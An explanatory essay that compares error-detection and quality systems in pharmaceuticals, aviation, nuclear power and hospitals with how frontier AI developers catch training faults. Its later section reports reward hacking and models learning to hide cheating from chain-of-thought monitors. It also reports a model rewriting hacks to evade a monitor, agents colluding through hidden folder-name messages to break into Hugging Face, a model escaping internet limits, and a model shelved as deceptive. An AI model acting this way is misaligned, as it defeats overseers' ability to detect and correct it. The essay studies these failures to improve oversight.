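This is weak evidence for that conclusion. The difference of 0.11 points is less than a tenth of the standard deviation of the answers. It looks highly significant because the test treats more than 36,000 answers as independent, although each questionnaire supplied about 100 of them. There was no comparison group, and the number of answers varied greatly from year to year. The yearly average rose from 3.17 to 3.43 between 2007 and 2008, both of which count as "before". It fell to 3.26 in 2013 and reached 3.74 in 2017. Ratings of management, which Q10 strongly emphasizes, did not improve.

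In a smaller study, *Improving Pharmaceutical Manufacturing Performance*, Macher and Nickerson looked more closely at how 42 plants owned by 19 manufacturers handled errors. Plants that recorded and tracked deviations electronically generally performed better, with shorter production times and, in some types of plant, fewer failed batches over time. Plants also tended to do better when people close to the shop floor could make decisions about deviations and failed lots.

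In the same study, plants that used process analytical technology, the instruments the FDA was promoting, generally performed worse. Macher and Nickerson suggest that plants with difficult processes may have been more likely to buy the instruments, which probably did not cause the poor performance. The encouraging results need similar caution, because a well-run plant may have both good software and few failed batches.

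In its 2025 white paper on the economics of quality, the FDA later made the much bolder claim that targeted investments can cut defects by more than half and waste by 75%. Two lawyers, Claud and Schwartz (2025), point out in *CDER White Paper Promotes FDA's View of the Benefits of Investing* that the white paper relies heavily on case studies and anecdotes. These may show what a plant can achieve when a project succeeds, but not what an average plant should expect.

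### Aviation after 1998

The FAA says the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. It credits the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, along with new aircraft, regulations and other activities.

The size of the fall depends on the measure. The White House commission's goal was an 80% cut in the rate of fatal accidents, and in October 2007 the New York Times reported that this rate had fallen by 65%. The FAA's higher figure is for fatality risk, which also reflects the share of people on board who died. By that measure, an accident that kills one passenger out of 100 counts for much less than one that kills everyone.

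The baseline also makes the improvement look larger. The goal used 1994 to 1996, when the crashes of USAir flight 427, ValuJet flight 592 and TWA flight 800 killed 472 people. The government set up the commission because of the TWA crash. After such unusually bad years, the next few would probably have been better even if nobody had changed anything.

Flying was also getting safer long before the team existed. Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has estimated that the risk of death per passenger boarding worldwide was about one in 350,000 in 1968–1977, one in 1.3 million in 1988–1997 and one in 2.7 million in 1998–2007. The risk had been roughly halving every decade.

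If American risk had also halved without the team, 50% of the original risk would have remained in 2008. In fact 17% remained, so the team's work, other American measures and luck would together have removed about two-thirds of that 50%. This estimate is rough because the worldwide trend includes the effects of other countries' safety programmes.

Shared flight data can explain little of the fall, because national pooling began only near the end of the period. The effect of the team's studies of past crashes is also hard to separate from the effect of better aircraft, because one of the team's main remedies was better equipment. The terrain warning systems prevented crashes, but the crash studies helped persuade airlines and regulators that they were worth buying.

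The period after 2008 is a better test of pooled data. Between the Colgan Air crash in February 2009 and the end of 2024, no accident on a US passenger airline killed more than one person. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard.

The NTSB searched existing records for earlier close calls there and found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner came within about one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The data had contained evidence of the danger for more than three years, but the FAA did not act on it in time. As at Davis-Besse, people had collected the evidence without identifying the fault.

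### Nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

Unplanned shutdowns are a useful measure because operators cannot hide them. Most begin with a scram, the rapid insertion of control rods to stop the nuclear reaction. A scram at high power puts heavy stress on equipment, and each one is another chance for a safety system to fail.

David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident*, studied 5,349 periods of operation, each from restart to the next shutdown, at 47 American reactors that were operating before 1976. They estimated the risk of an unplanned shutdown while a reactor was running, rather than relying on simple yearly counts, which can mislead because a reactor closed for repairs cannot shut down again. They also allowed for recent refuelling and repairs, because a reactor that has just restarted after a long repair is more likely to fail.

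| Period | Average run before any shutdown | Risk of an unplanned shutdown compared with 1976–1979 |
|---|---|---|
| 1976–1979 | 26 days | — |
| 1980–1985 | 33 days | 20% lower |
| 1986–1991 | 53 days | 49% lower |

The statistical uncertainty is small. For the last period, the plausible range is a fall of 44% to 54%. The risk fell significantly at 27 of the 47 reactors and rose significantly at none. Most of the improvement was at reactors that had been worse than average. At Oconee 1 in South Carolina, for example, the risk fell from 68% above the original average to 50% below it.

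The timing fits the history of INPO, the utilities' own institute, which had little power over chief executives until the mid-1980s. The two reactors at Peach Bottom, where the company had resisted the institute's criticism for years, showed no significant improvement over the whole period. But David and colleagues cannot separate the institute's effect from the NRC's, because the NRC was demanding changes at the same time and no group of American reactors was free of both.

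Other measures improved too. American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. The NRC counted what it called significant events, such as the failure of an important safety system. These fell from roughly two per reactor in 1985 to less than a tenth of that by 2000. Deciding which events are significant takes judgement, so this count is less reliable than the number of shutdowns.

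But high output can be a misleading sign of safety. A plant may run for longer because its equipment is sound or because managers are putting off repairs. Davis-Besse was also considered a good performer in the years before workers found the hole in its reactor lid.

The profit motive may also explain some of the later improvement. From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices. A shutdown hurt these companies' profits more than it had hurt the utilities', because regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the reactors that were sold with those that utilities kept, before and after the sales. Fires, unplanned shutdowns and serious enforcement actions became less common at the reactors that were sold, though such events are rare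 and the estimates are imprecise. Other economists found that output at these reactors rose by ten percentage points.

Lei and Tsai (*Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, 2019) corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods of this research. The estimated effect on unplanned shutdowns became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. A cautious reading is that the sales did not make reactors less safe and may have helped a little. The sales cannot explain the improvements of the 1980s because they happened later.

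Even if profit explains the improvement, quality systems could also have helped. Hausman suggests that the new owners improved management and maintenance to avoid costly shutdowns, so profit may have given them a reason to use the routines they already had. She adds that this incentive depends on a regulator strong enough to close an unsafe plant, and may not hold for a plant about to close anyway.

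Careful reviews before a plant opened may also have found faults early. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) reports that reactors whose operating licences took longer to review had fewer reportable safety events later, even after allowing for many other differences. This is a correlation, and delay alone does not make a reactor safer.

### Certified companies and companies that use the system

ISO 9001, the general quality standard, allows a larger comparison, because some companies in an industry are certified and similar ones are not. In 2010 David Levine and Michael Toffel compared nearly 1,000 certified companies in California with similar uncertified ones. The certified companies were more likely to survive, and their sales and employment grew faster. They also became slightly more likely to report no injuries in a year, but their total injury costs did not clearly fall.

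In 2006 Ann Terlaak and Andrew King found that American factories grew faster after certification, and that the effect was greater where buyers had more trouble judging suppliers. This suggests that the certificate works partly as an advertisement, which could attract customers even if the factory's products stayed the same. So business success after certification does not prove that a company makes fewer errors.

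Eitan Naveh and Alfred Marcus tried to separate having the system from using it. They surveyed certified companies and asked whether staff relied on the standard in their daily work and used it as a starting point for further changes. Companies where staff did so reported better operating performance, but installing the system was not enough by itself. Managers were judging their own companies, so those proud of their system may have rated both its use and its results generously. Even so, the finding suggests that studies comparing certified and uncertified companies lump together certified companies that use the system and those that merely have it.

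### Can any system prevent the worst accidents?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will eventually have serious accidents however well people manage them. He called these accidents "normal" because they result from the system's design, not because they happen often.

The argument depends on two properties, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that nobody expected, as when a stuck valve at Three Mile Island made the water level appear to rise. In a tightly coupled system, one failure leads quickly to the next, with little time to stop it. A nuclear reactor has both properties, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department rarely causes the others to fail.

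Perrow thought that complex, tightly coupled systems make contradictory demands on managers. Operators need freedom to work out what is happening because the system is complex, but tight coupling leaves no time for discussion, so managers also need central control and drilled responses. Extra safety devices may not help, since each one adds parts that can fail or confuse the operators.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that seemed to manage such risks well. They spent time on aircraft carriers, in air traffic control centres and at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, which by then had recovered from the mirror-image drawing mistake. These "high-reliability organisations" trained constantly, had backups for important people and equipment, and treated small errors as warnings.

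They also seemed to answer Perrow's contradiction. On an aircraft carrier, officers normally give the orders, but during flight operations even a junior sailor who sees a hazard can stop a landing. Authority moves to whoever has the relevant information, then returns to the usual hierarchy.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. There had never been an accidental nuclear explosion or war, so this history seemed to favour high reliability theory. If that theory was right, Sagan expected to find few serious near misses and organisations that had learned well from each. If Perrow was right, there would be many near misses, and the organisations would often hide or misread them.

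Sagan found many near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, a wiring error made the wrong alarm sound, and pilots prepared to take off in nuclear-armed fighters. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

Another case supported Perrow's warning about backups. The Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar base at Thule, Greenland, so that if communications failed, the crew could report whether the base had been attacked. In January 1968 that bomber, carrying four hydrogen bombs, crashed a few miles from the base. If a bomb had exploded and destroyed the base, commanders could have mistaken the accident for the attack that the bomber was there to detect.

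Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. La Porte replied that the Berkeley researchers had described how a few unusual organisations did much better than expected, and how hard this was to maintain. He said they had never claimed that good organisation could make accidents impossible. Sagan's cases can also be read either way, because in each one something stopped the error from becoming a catastrophe.

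The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued that Three Mile Island, Perrow's leading example, was foreseeable given the near miss at Davis-Besse and the engineers' warnings, and that ordinary management could have prevented it. Perrow replies to such arguments that organisations receive many warnings, and the important ones are obvious only afterwards. That is a fair point about a single memo, but it is weaker when someone draws a warning from a real event, names the danger and proposes a remedy, as Bert Dunn did.

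The statistics cannot settle the dispute. David and colleagues show that managers can make ordinary failures much rarer, but Perrow's claim is about rare combinations of failures. American power reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since 1980 without another meltdown. By the same arithmetic as for the sampled bottles, we can be 95% confident that the risk is no higher than three in 4,500, or about one in 1,500 per reactor each year. At that upper limit, 94 reactors would still have a meltdown every 16 years on average. The true risk may be far lower, but the record is too short to show it.

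### How paperwork displaces attention

Forms take time that people could spend looking at the work. They can also make managers feel safe without good reason. Drew Rae and colleagues at Griffith University in Australia use the term "safety clutter" for procedures and documents that add nothing to safety. Clutter tends to accumulate because managers look responsible when they add a form after an accident, and may be blamed for the next accident if they remove one.

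The safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod missed the danger that destroyed one of the aircraft in September 2006. A safety case is a document meant to identify an aircraft's hazards and show that they are under control. The Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had been completed recently, but about 40% of the hazards were left open. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people preparing it had treated the work as a formality because they assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years was safe.

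Defenders of quality systems reply that the flaws in this document don't justify having none. Without records, an organisation cannot notice that the same fault has occurred on three shifts, or check whether last year's remedy worked. The missing record of Boeing's door plug shows that too little paperwork can also be dangerous. Nor do written procedures have to stop people thinking. Paul Schulman, who studied Diablo Canyon, found more than 4,000 written procedures there, but staff argued about them and constantly revised them.

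Surgical checklists provide an unusually direct test of both views. Before an operation, the surgical team uses the list to confirm aloud the patient's identity, the procedure and other essentials. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and major complications from 11% to 7%. The study had no separate comparison group, and the hospitals had volunteered and received training and attention from the researchers.

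Ontario then required all its hospitals to report whether they used a checklist. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after each adopted one. Deaths fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that chance could explain, and complications hardly changed. But complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% in a trial that introduced the checklist to surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals in random order.

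The Norwegian departments received training before they started using the checklist, while many Ontario hospitals adopted it with little preparation. The Ontario hospitals reported using it in more than 90% of operations, but the researchers did not observe whether surgical teams stopped to talk or only ticked the boxes.

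## How far have frontier AI developers got by late 2026?

Frontier AI developers test their models, monitor them, investigate some of their failures and publish part of what they find. But in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed the same kind of training error, which had affected more than one model before their staff noticed it. No law yet requires either company to run a full quality management system for training general-purpose models.

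### Why developers try not to score a model's reasoning

Modern AI models write out their intermediate steps, called the chain of thought (CoT), before answering a hard question. People can read this text, and so can a second AI model that checks it for problems. In the 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers used the model GPT-4o to monitor a more advanced model doing coding tasks. GPT-4o detected cheating much better when it could read the chain of thought than when it had only the model's actions and outputs.

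Much of a model's training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, then a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each attempt is called an episode.

Suppose a model can't fix a bug, writes in its reasoning that it will edit the test instead, and does so. A scorer that sees only the result may wrongly give it full marks, but a monitor that reads the reasoning can still find the plan. If the scorer also sees the reasoning and deducts marks for the plan, the model can raise its score either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. The OpenAI researchers found that under strong pressure of this kind, a model learned to leave its intentions out of its reasoning and kept cheating. Developers therefore try not to show the scorer the reasoning. The FDA avoids reading drug companies' internal audits for a similar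 reason, since a record is less useful for finding faults if it can be used against whoever wrote it.

### The error in Anthropic's models

In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to its report on Claude Opus 4.5 stating that it had continued not to train on the model's chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025). Two months later, it reported an exception in the next model, Opus 4.6. A technical error had caused the scoring to take the model's reasoning into account in fewer than 0.01% of episodes, mostly late in training. In all of these episodes, a simulated user asked for long reports on subjects related to misuse.

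In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed a separate and much larger error in its risk report on a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. In about 8% of that model's training episodes, the code that calculated rewards had received the model's reasoning. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The same error had affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and nobody had found it when Anthropic reported the smaller error in Opus 4.6.

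Anthropic said it did not know whether the error had significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. It thought it plausible that the error had affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

Later models had the problem too. Opus 4.7 had it in 7.8% of episodes, according to a reader's comment on *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post by Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that technical errors had exposed Opus 4.8's reasoning in about 0.1% of episodes. That is a large improvement, but an effectiveness check is supposed to reveal faults that, like this one, come back after they are discovered.

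Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after the first error, at least enough to prevent another of the same kind. It also lists an earlier case, Opus 4 in 2025, when the company seems to have been unclear about whether it wanted to avoid training on the reasoning. Redwood speculates that many groups were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. If so, this resembles what happened to Bert Dunn's memo at Babcock & Wilcox, where each person could assume someone else would deal with it.

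### Would a simple check have caught it?

Redwood suggests that someone could have looked at 100 random examples of exactly what the scorer received. With a fault in 8% of episodes, the chance that at least one example would contain reasoning is 1 − 0.92^100, or 99.98%, using the same formula as for the mislabelled bottles.

| Error | Share of episodes | Chance that 100 checks find it | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
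|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.1% | 10% | 2,995 |
| First error in Opus 4.6 | 0.01% at most | 1% at most | About 30,000 |

An afternoon's check would almost certainly have found the large error but would probably have missed the small one. Finding the large error in Opus 4.6 would therefore have been a fairer test of the company's routines.

These figures apply to a reviewer who draws from the whole training run and knows that the reasoning should not be there. Redwood thinks a failure to communicate this may have been part of the problem. Checking is also harder before the first model is trained, because the team may not yet have a representative sample of tasks. But a check on Opus 4.6 could still have protected Mythos Preview.

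Rare faults need a different method. Redwood proposes changing only the reasoning in randomly chosen episodes and running the scorer again. If the score changes by more than its usual random variation, the reasoning is affecting it. A computer can do this for a very large number of episodes, much as the label count in the drug plant covers the whole batch. One reader of the post pointed out that software companies routinely run automatic tests like this before releasing anything.

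Redwood estimates that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 would have taken a few hours of one person's time, and that building a fairly reliable process for catching such errors before training would have taken a couple of weeks. These are outsiders' guesses, and Anthropic's systems may be harder to check than they look. But even if the work took ten times as long, it would be a small effort for a company of Anthropic's size.

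### How much harm did it do?

One reader objected that the error probably had no effect. They argued that scoring office work or computer use only requires checking whether the model finished the task, so the reasoning would not have affected the score. Others replied that scorers often apply broader standards, and that even one judging only task completion might mark down an openly stated plan to cheat. Anthropic's account partly supports this reply. Anthropic reports that the reasoning reached preference models in some cases, which are AI models that judge how good a response is rather than programs that check for one right answer.

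The tests on later models are mildly reassuring. Anthropic measured how well each model could follow instructions about its own reasoning, such as avoiding a particular word. A model that can do this easily might also be able to leave out something a monitor needs. Scores were highest in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, both affected by the error, and then fell in the next two releases. Opus 4.7 had the error in almost as many episodes as Mythos Preview, so it should have scored about as high if the error were the main cause of the high scores. Opus 4.8 was also about as likely as other recent Claude models to write down the method it used to solve a problem.

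An older result is harder to interpret. In one test, researchers tell a model to carry out a harmful side task without arousing a monitor's suspicion. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26%. Anthropic suggested that this might be because the models learned from earlier models' reasoning. It offered this explanation in February, before it reported the larger error, so it could not compare the two possible causes. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, thinks the accidents were not the main reason that Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do.

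Redwood accepts that the direct harm was probably limited. Anthropic did not rely much on written reasoning to argue that Mythos Preview was safe, and Redwood does not treat the errors as typical of the company's safety work. It criticizes Anthropic's process because staff who can fail to notice for months that training is not following the plan could make the same kind of mistake with a test on which the safety of a more dangerous model depends. This is the reasoning behind reporting near misses, and it is sound even if the objector is right about the harm.

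### OpenAI's similar error

In its post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the scoring. OpenAI then disclosed that it had made the same mistake by giving the reasoning to AI models that scored some of the training for its recent models. In the training of one of these recent models, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected scorer handled 1.5% of the episodes.

OpenAI found the error by building a system that automatically detects this kind of training and applying it to past training runs. Such a system is better than a spot check because it can find rare faults and be rerun on every new model. But it found the error only after OpenAI had trained the models. Checking 100 random episodes would have had about a 78% chance of catching a fault that affected 1.5% of episodes.

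OpenAI also checked whether the error had caused damage. It compared the scores given with and without access to the reasoning and found no easily measured difference. A measure of how much the reasoning reveals stayed fairly constant during the affected training. The company also repeated the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the error and got the same result.

OpenAI showed Redwood Research a draft and added information that Redwood had asked for. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimates that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern from the error. The remaining concern was about rare but important statements. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in one affected episode in a thousand, and the scorer marked it down each time, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without changing any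 of OpenAI's averages. The review puts the chance of something like this at about 3%.

To narrow that down, an outsider would need to know how much training took place, which OpenAI treats as a commercial secret. The reviewer wrote that the evidence would not persuade someone who suspected the company of choosing it selectively.

### Testing the monitors with known faults

The best public evidence that a developer's checks work comes from the same Anthropic report that disclosed the 8% error. Anthropic monitors training for reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task as intended. To test the monitor, staff gave it realistic examples of known tricks. It flagged about 90% of the tricks often enough that Anthropic would have treated them as a severe problem. The tricks it missed included a model stating a wrong answer so confidently that the scorer accepted it.

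Anthropic then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite examples that the monitor had reliably caught, to make them harder to detect. The monitor still rated every example as severe after one attempt. When Mythos Preview could read the monitor's reasoning and try up to 50 edits, about 40% of the examples were rated less than severe. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against the monitor.

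Few of the drug plants or airlines in the earlier studies published such a detection rate. But the 90% rate applies to tricks that Anthropic already knew about. The company's most worrying observations of Mythos Preview came from employees using an early version for real work, not from its planned tests. Anthropic has since acknowledged that it did not know how risky the model was when it first let staff use it.

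Its response followed the steps of corrective action fairly closely. Staff looked for a cause and decided that training had not covered situations like these. They added training tasks that penalise a model for actions such as giving itself permissions it was not granted. They kept these tasks different from the tests, so that a better result later would be evidence of better behaviour rather than just practice on the tests.

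### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself.) OpenAI was testing whether the agents could find and exploit security flaws, and had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. Although the agents were supposed to work separately, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had concluded that their tasks were impossible and were looking for ways to fool the scoring system.

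Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* describes earlier signs. In May, during training, agents left notes for each other through an internal service for installing software. By late May they had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it in early July. On 8 July agents began hiding messages in the names of its folders, and within hours more than 50 agents had found them.

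It is unclear when staff first noticed the notes. By early July they knew enough to rebuild the service, which closed one route, but the agents still had a reason to communicate and another way to do it. Workers at Davis-Besse had similarly kept changing the clogged filters without fixing what was clogging them.

OpenAI then let METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, investigate. Airlines and nuclear utilities took decades to accept outside investigations as normal. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

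Three people could not read that much material in the time available. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the break-in. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught one. Relying on a participant's account makes the investigation weaker than it looks, however honest the investigators are.

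METR has asked developers to make such investigations routine by logging incidents systematically and letting independent researchers lead or review the inquiry into the worst of them, with access to the models and the training data. This would amount to a nonconformance record and a search for causes. Developers would have many incidents to log. In May 2026 METR used information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to describe 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

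### A shelved model and a resignation

In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

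The decision shows that OpenAI's tests can stop a product at some cost to the company. It is also an example of older quality control, because staff inspected a nearly finished model and rejected it. OpenAI's own staff set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, so outsiders cannot know how many earlier models would have failed.

A few days later David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, published an essay in The Atlantic explaining why he had resigned. He had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its framework for managing severe risks and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, his main criticism is of OpenAI's reliance on "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when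 problems appear. Robinson argues that this guarantees some failures, and that these get worse as models become more capable.

In one of Robinson's examples, from after the Hugging Face incident, a model in training got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI's monitoring alerted employees but did not automatically shut the model down, though it was designed to, according to *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר* in the Israeli business newspaper Globes. Robinson also noted that Anthropic had once switched off some of its own safeguards by mistake through incorrect settings. He blames how quickly and flexibly people at these companies work, and wants the layers of backup found in nuclear power and aviation, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*.

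In *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. The company also said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring.

The two accounts are compatible. The shelved model supports OpenAI's statement that it sometimes stops, and the failed shutdown supports Robinson's claim that its safeguards are not reliable enough. Robinson is a valuable witness because he saw the company's routines from the inside for years, but he is one former employee arguing a case, and the incidents he cites were already public. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* adds that he thought the culture was almost impossible to change from within because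 everything moved so fast. His description fits the reactive level of Hudson's ladder, though the automated search for the scoring error suggests that at least one team is doing better.

### What laws and standards now ask for

The European Union's AI Act is the only major AI law with an article headed "quality management system". Article 17 requires documented procedures for design, testing, data, risk management, incident reporting and record-keeping, with named people accountable. It applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls part of a medical device. A company that trains a general-purpose model is covered only if it also provides a high-risk system. The article was due to apply from August 2026, but in May EU negotiators agreed to postpone it.

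The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must test them, assess and reduce severe risks, keep the models secure, and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can comply. A company that follows its safety chapter writes a risk framework, reviews it at least once a year, decides who is responsible for each risk, and normally brings in outside evaluators. Under the code, managers should also promote a healthy risk culture and not retaliate against staff who raise concerns. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

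California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. The penalty is up to $1 million for each violation.

| Rule or standard | Date | Does it bind frontier developers? |
|---|---|---|
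| ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems | Published December 2023 | No, companies choose whether to seek a certificate |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Yes, if they offer models in the EU |
| EU code of practice | Published July 2025 | Only through a company's own decision to sign |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes, with the main duties for those with revenue above $500 million |
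| EU AI Act, Article 17 | December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, under the agreed delay | Only for high-risk systems they provide |
| prEN 18286, the draft European quality standard | Draft opened for comment in October 2025 | No, it would help companies show that they meet Article 17 |

ISO/IEC 42001 comes closest to a full quality system. Like ISO 9001, it calls for internal audits, management reviews and corrective action. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had earned certification. Anthropic's later errors show that a certified company can miss a fault that 36 random checks would probably have found, though they do not show that the certificate was undeserved.

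These laws require reports about serious incidents, which mostly means events that cause harm or come close to catastrophe. Sending a model's reasoning to the wrong program probably does not qualify. Anthropic and OpenAI published their errors voluntarily, and a competitor that made the same mistake and kept quiet might well have broken no rule.

### Who checks from outside

No American law requires an outside audit of a frontier developer. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required one every year. Under SB 53, companies only have to describe how they use outside assessors. On 29 September 2026, after a meeting at the White House, leading AI companies committed to internal controls and to bringing in outside analysts. The commitments are voluntary, and the companies presented them as an alternative to government rules.

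Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded an institute in January 2026 to promote audits of whole companies. He and his colleagues proposed four levels of assurance, ranging from one that resembles the limited outside testing developers already allow to one rigorous enough for countries to rely on in a treaty.

The reasoning errors show why access to training records matters. An auditor with those records could draw 100 examples and find the 8% error in a day, while one who could only question the finished model might never discover what its scorer received during training. If an auditor had asked for the company's policy in late 2025, the company would probably have said, sincerely, that it did not train on the reasoning.

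### The three dates

The date of the first rules depends on the jurisdiction. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, govern how companies obtain training data and how workers label it. The EU's rules followed in August 2025 and California's in January 2026.

Frontier developers do not yet have a binding date for the system requirement. The 2006 date for drugs comes from voluntary guidance, so July 2025, when the EU's voluntary code appeared, could arguably count as the equivalent. But the code is about severe risks. It has no provision for developers to record ordinary departures from their own training plans and trace each one to its cause, and the reasoning errors began as departures of that kind.

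Frontier AI developers have not shown that they have a working system for detecting errors. OpenAI's automated search and Anthropic's test with known tricks are evidence that parts of such a system work. But an easily detectable error lasted through several models, and agents rebuilt their message board within days of a repair.

Most of the evidence that could settle how far developers have got is inside the companies. Outsiders do not know how many nonconformances each developer records, what share its own checks find before anyone else does, how long faults exist before they are found, or how often they return after a fix. Outsiders know most about Anthropic and OpenAI because those two have published their mistakes, so a developer with fewer published mistakes may have looked less hard or disclosed less.

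## Does the pace of these industries tell us anything about AI?

We cannot use this history to predict how many years AI developers will need. The best-known estimate, eight years, comes from a single hospital group, and another health system has reported a large improvement in four years. The history is more useful for showing which parts of the work AI could speed up. AI can already do some technical checking much faster than people can, but it does little to help employees learn whether it is safe to report a mistake.

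### Where the eight-year estimate comes from

In March 2023 Raemon, a writer on the online forum LessWrong, argued that AI companies needed to start changing their habits immediately. OpenAI, for example, planned to use its models to help make more capable ones safe. Raemon thought this could work only if someone asked before every step whether the next model was safe to run, and if the company could stop when the answer was no. He expected stopping to be hard, because staff who didn't believe in the danger would work around slow procedures, and researchers who objected to a pause could take their knowledge to a competitor.

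Raemon used a graph from Genesis Health System, a hospital group in Iowa, to estimate how long such a change might take. It showed serious safety events falling over about eight years of sustained effort by managers. Eight years from March 2023, when he was writing, would be March 2031, and some people at AI companies expected human-level AI before then. He concluded that a company that wanted to be ready had to begin right away.

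The figures come from a study by five researchers, four of whom worked for Genesis. *Implementation of a patient safety program at a tertiary health system* (Cropper, Harb and colleagues, 2018) describes a programme with seven parts, including safety coaches, short team meetings and recognition for staff who caught errors. Serious events fell steadily over nine years, but the researchers' main evidence that the programme caused the fall is that the two happened together.

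Raemon's earlier post, *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, explains how Genesis counted these events. A serious safety event is a departure from the standard of care that reaches a patient and causes more than minor temporary harm. Staff report anything unusual, and a specialist decides whether to ask for an investigation. The count could fall because staff report less or reviewers become more lenient, even if care stays the same. But Genesis recorded more safety success stories from its staff over the period, so a drop in reporting is a less likely explanation.

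Raemon did not believe the claim in the report he read that serious events had fallen to zero. In a later review of his post, he assumed that the graph was exaggerated and confused, but he still thought it suggested a minimum time for such a change.

Results from other hospitals cast doubt on that minimum. One health system reported a 75% fall in serious events over four years, according to *Health System’s Program Reduces Serious Safety Events Everywhere* (2020). Community Health Systems, a hospital company in Tennessee, reported an 89% fall over about a decade (Becker's Hospital Review's *CHS cuts serious safety events by 89%*). Both organisations were describing their own successes, and hospitals whose programmes failed have less reason to publicise them.

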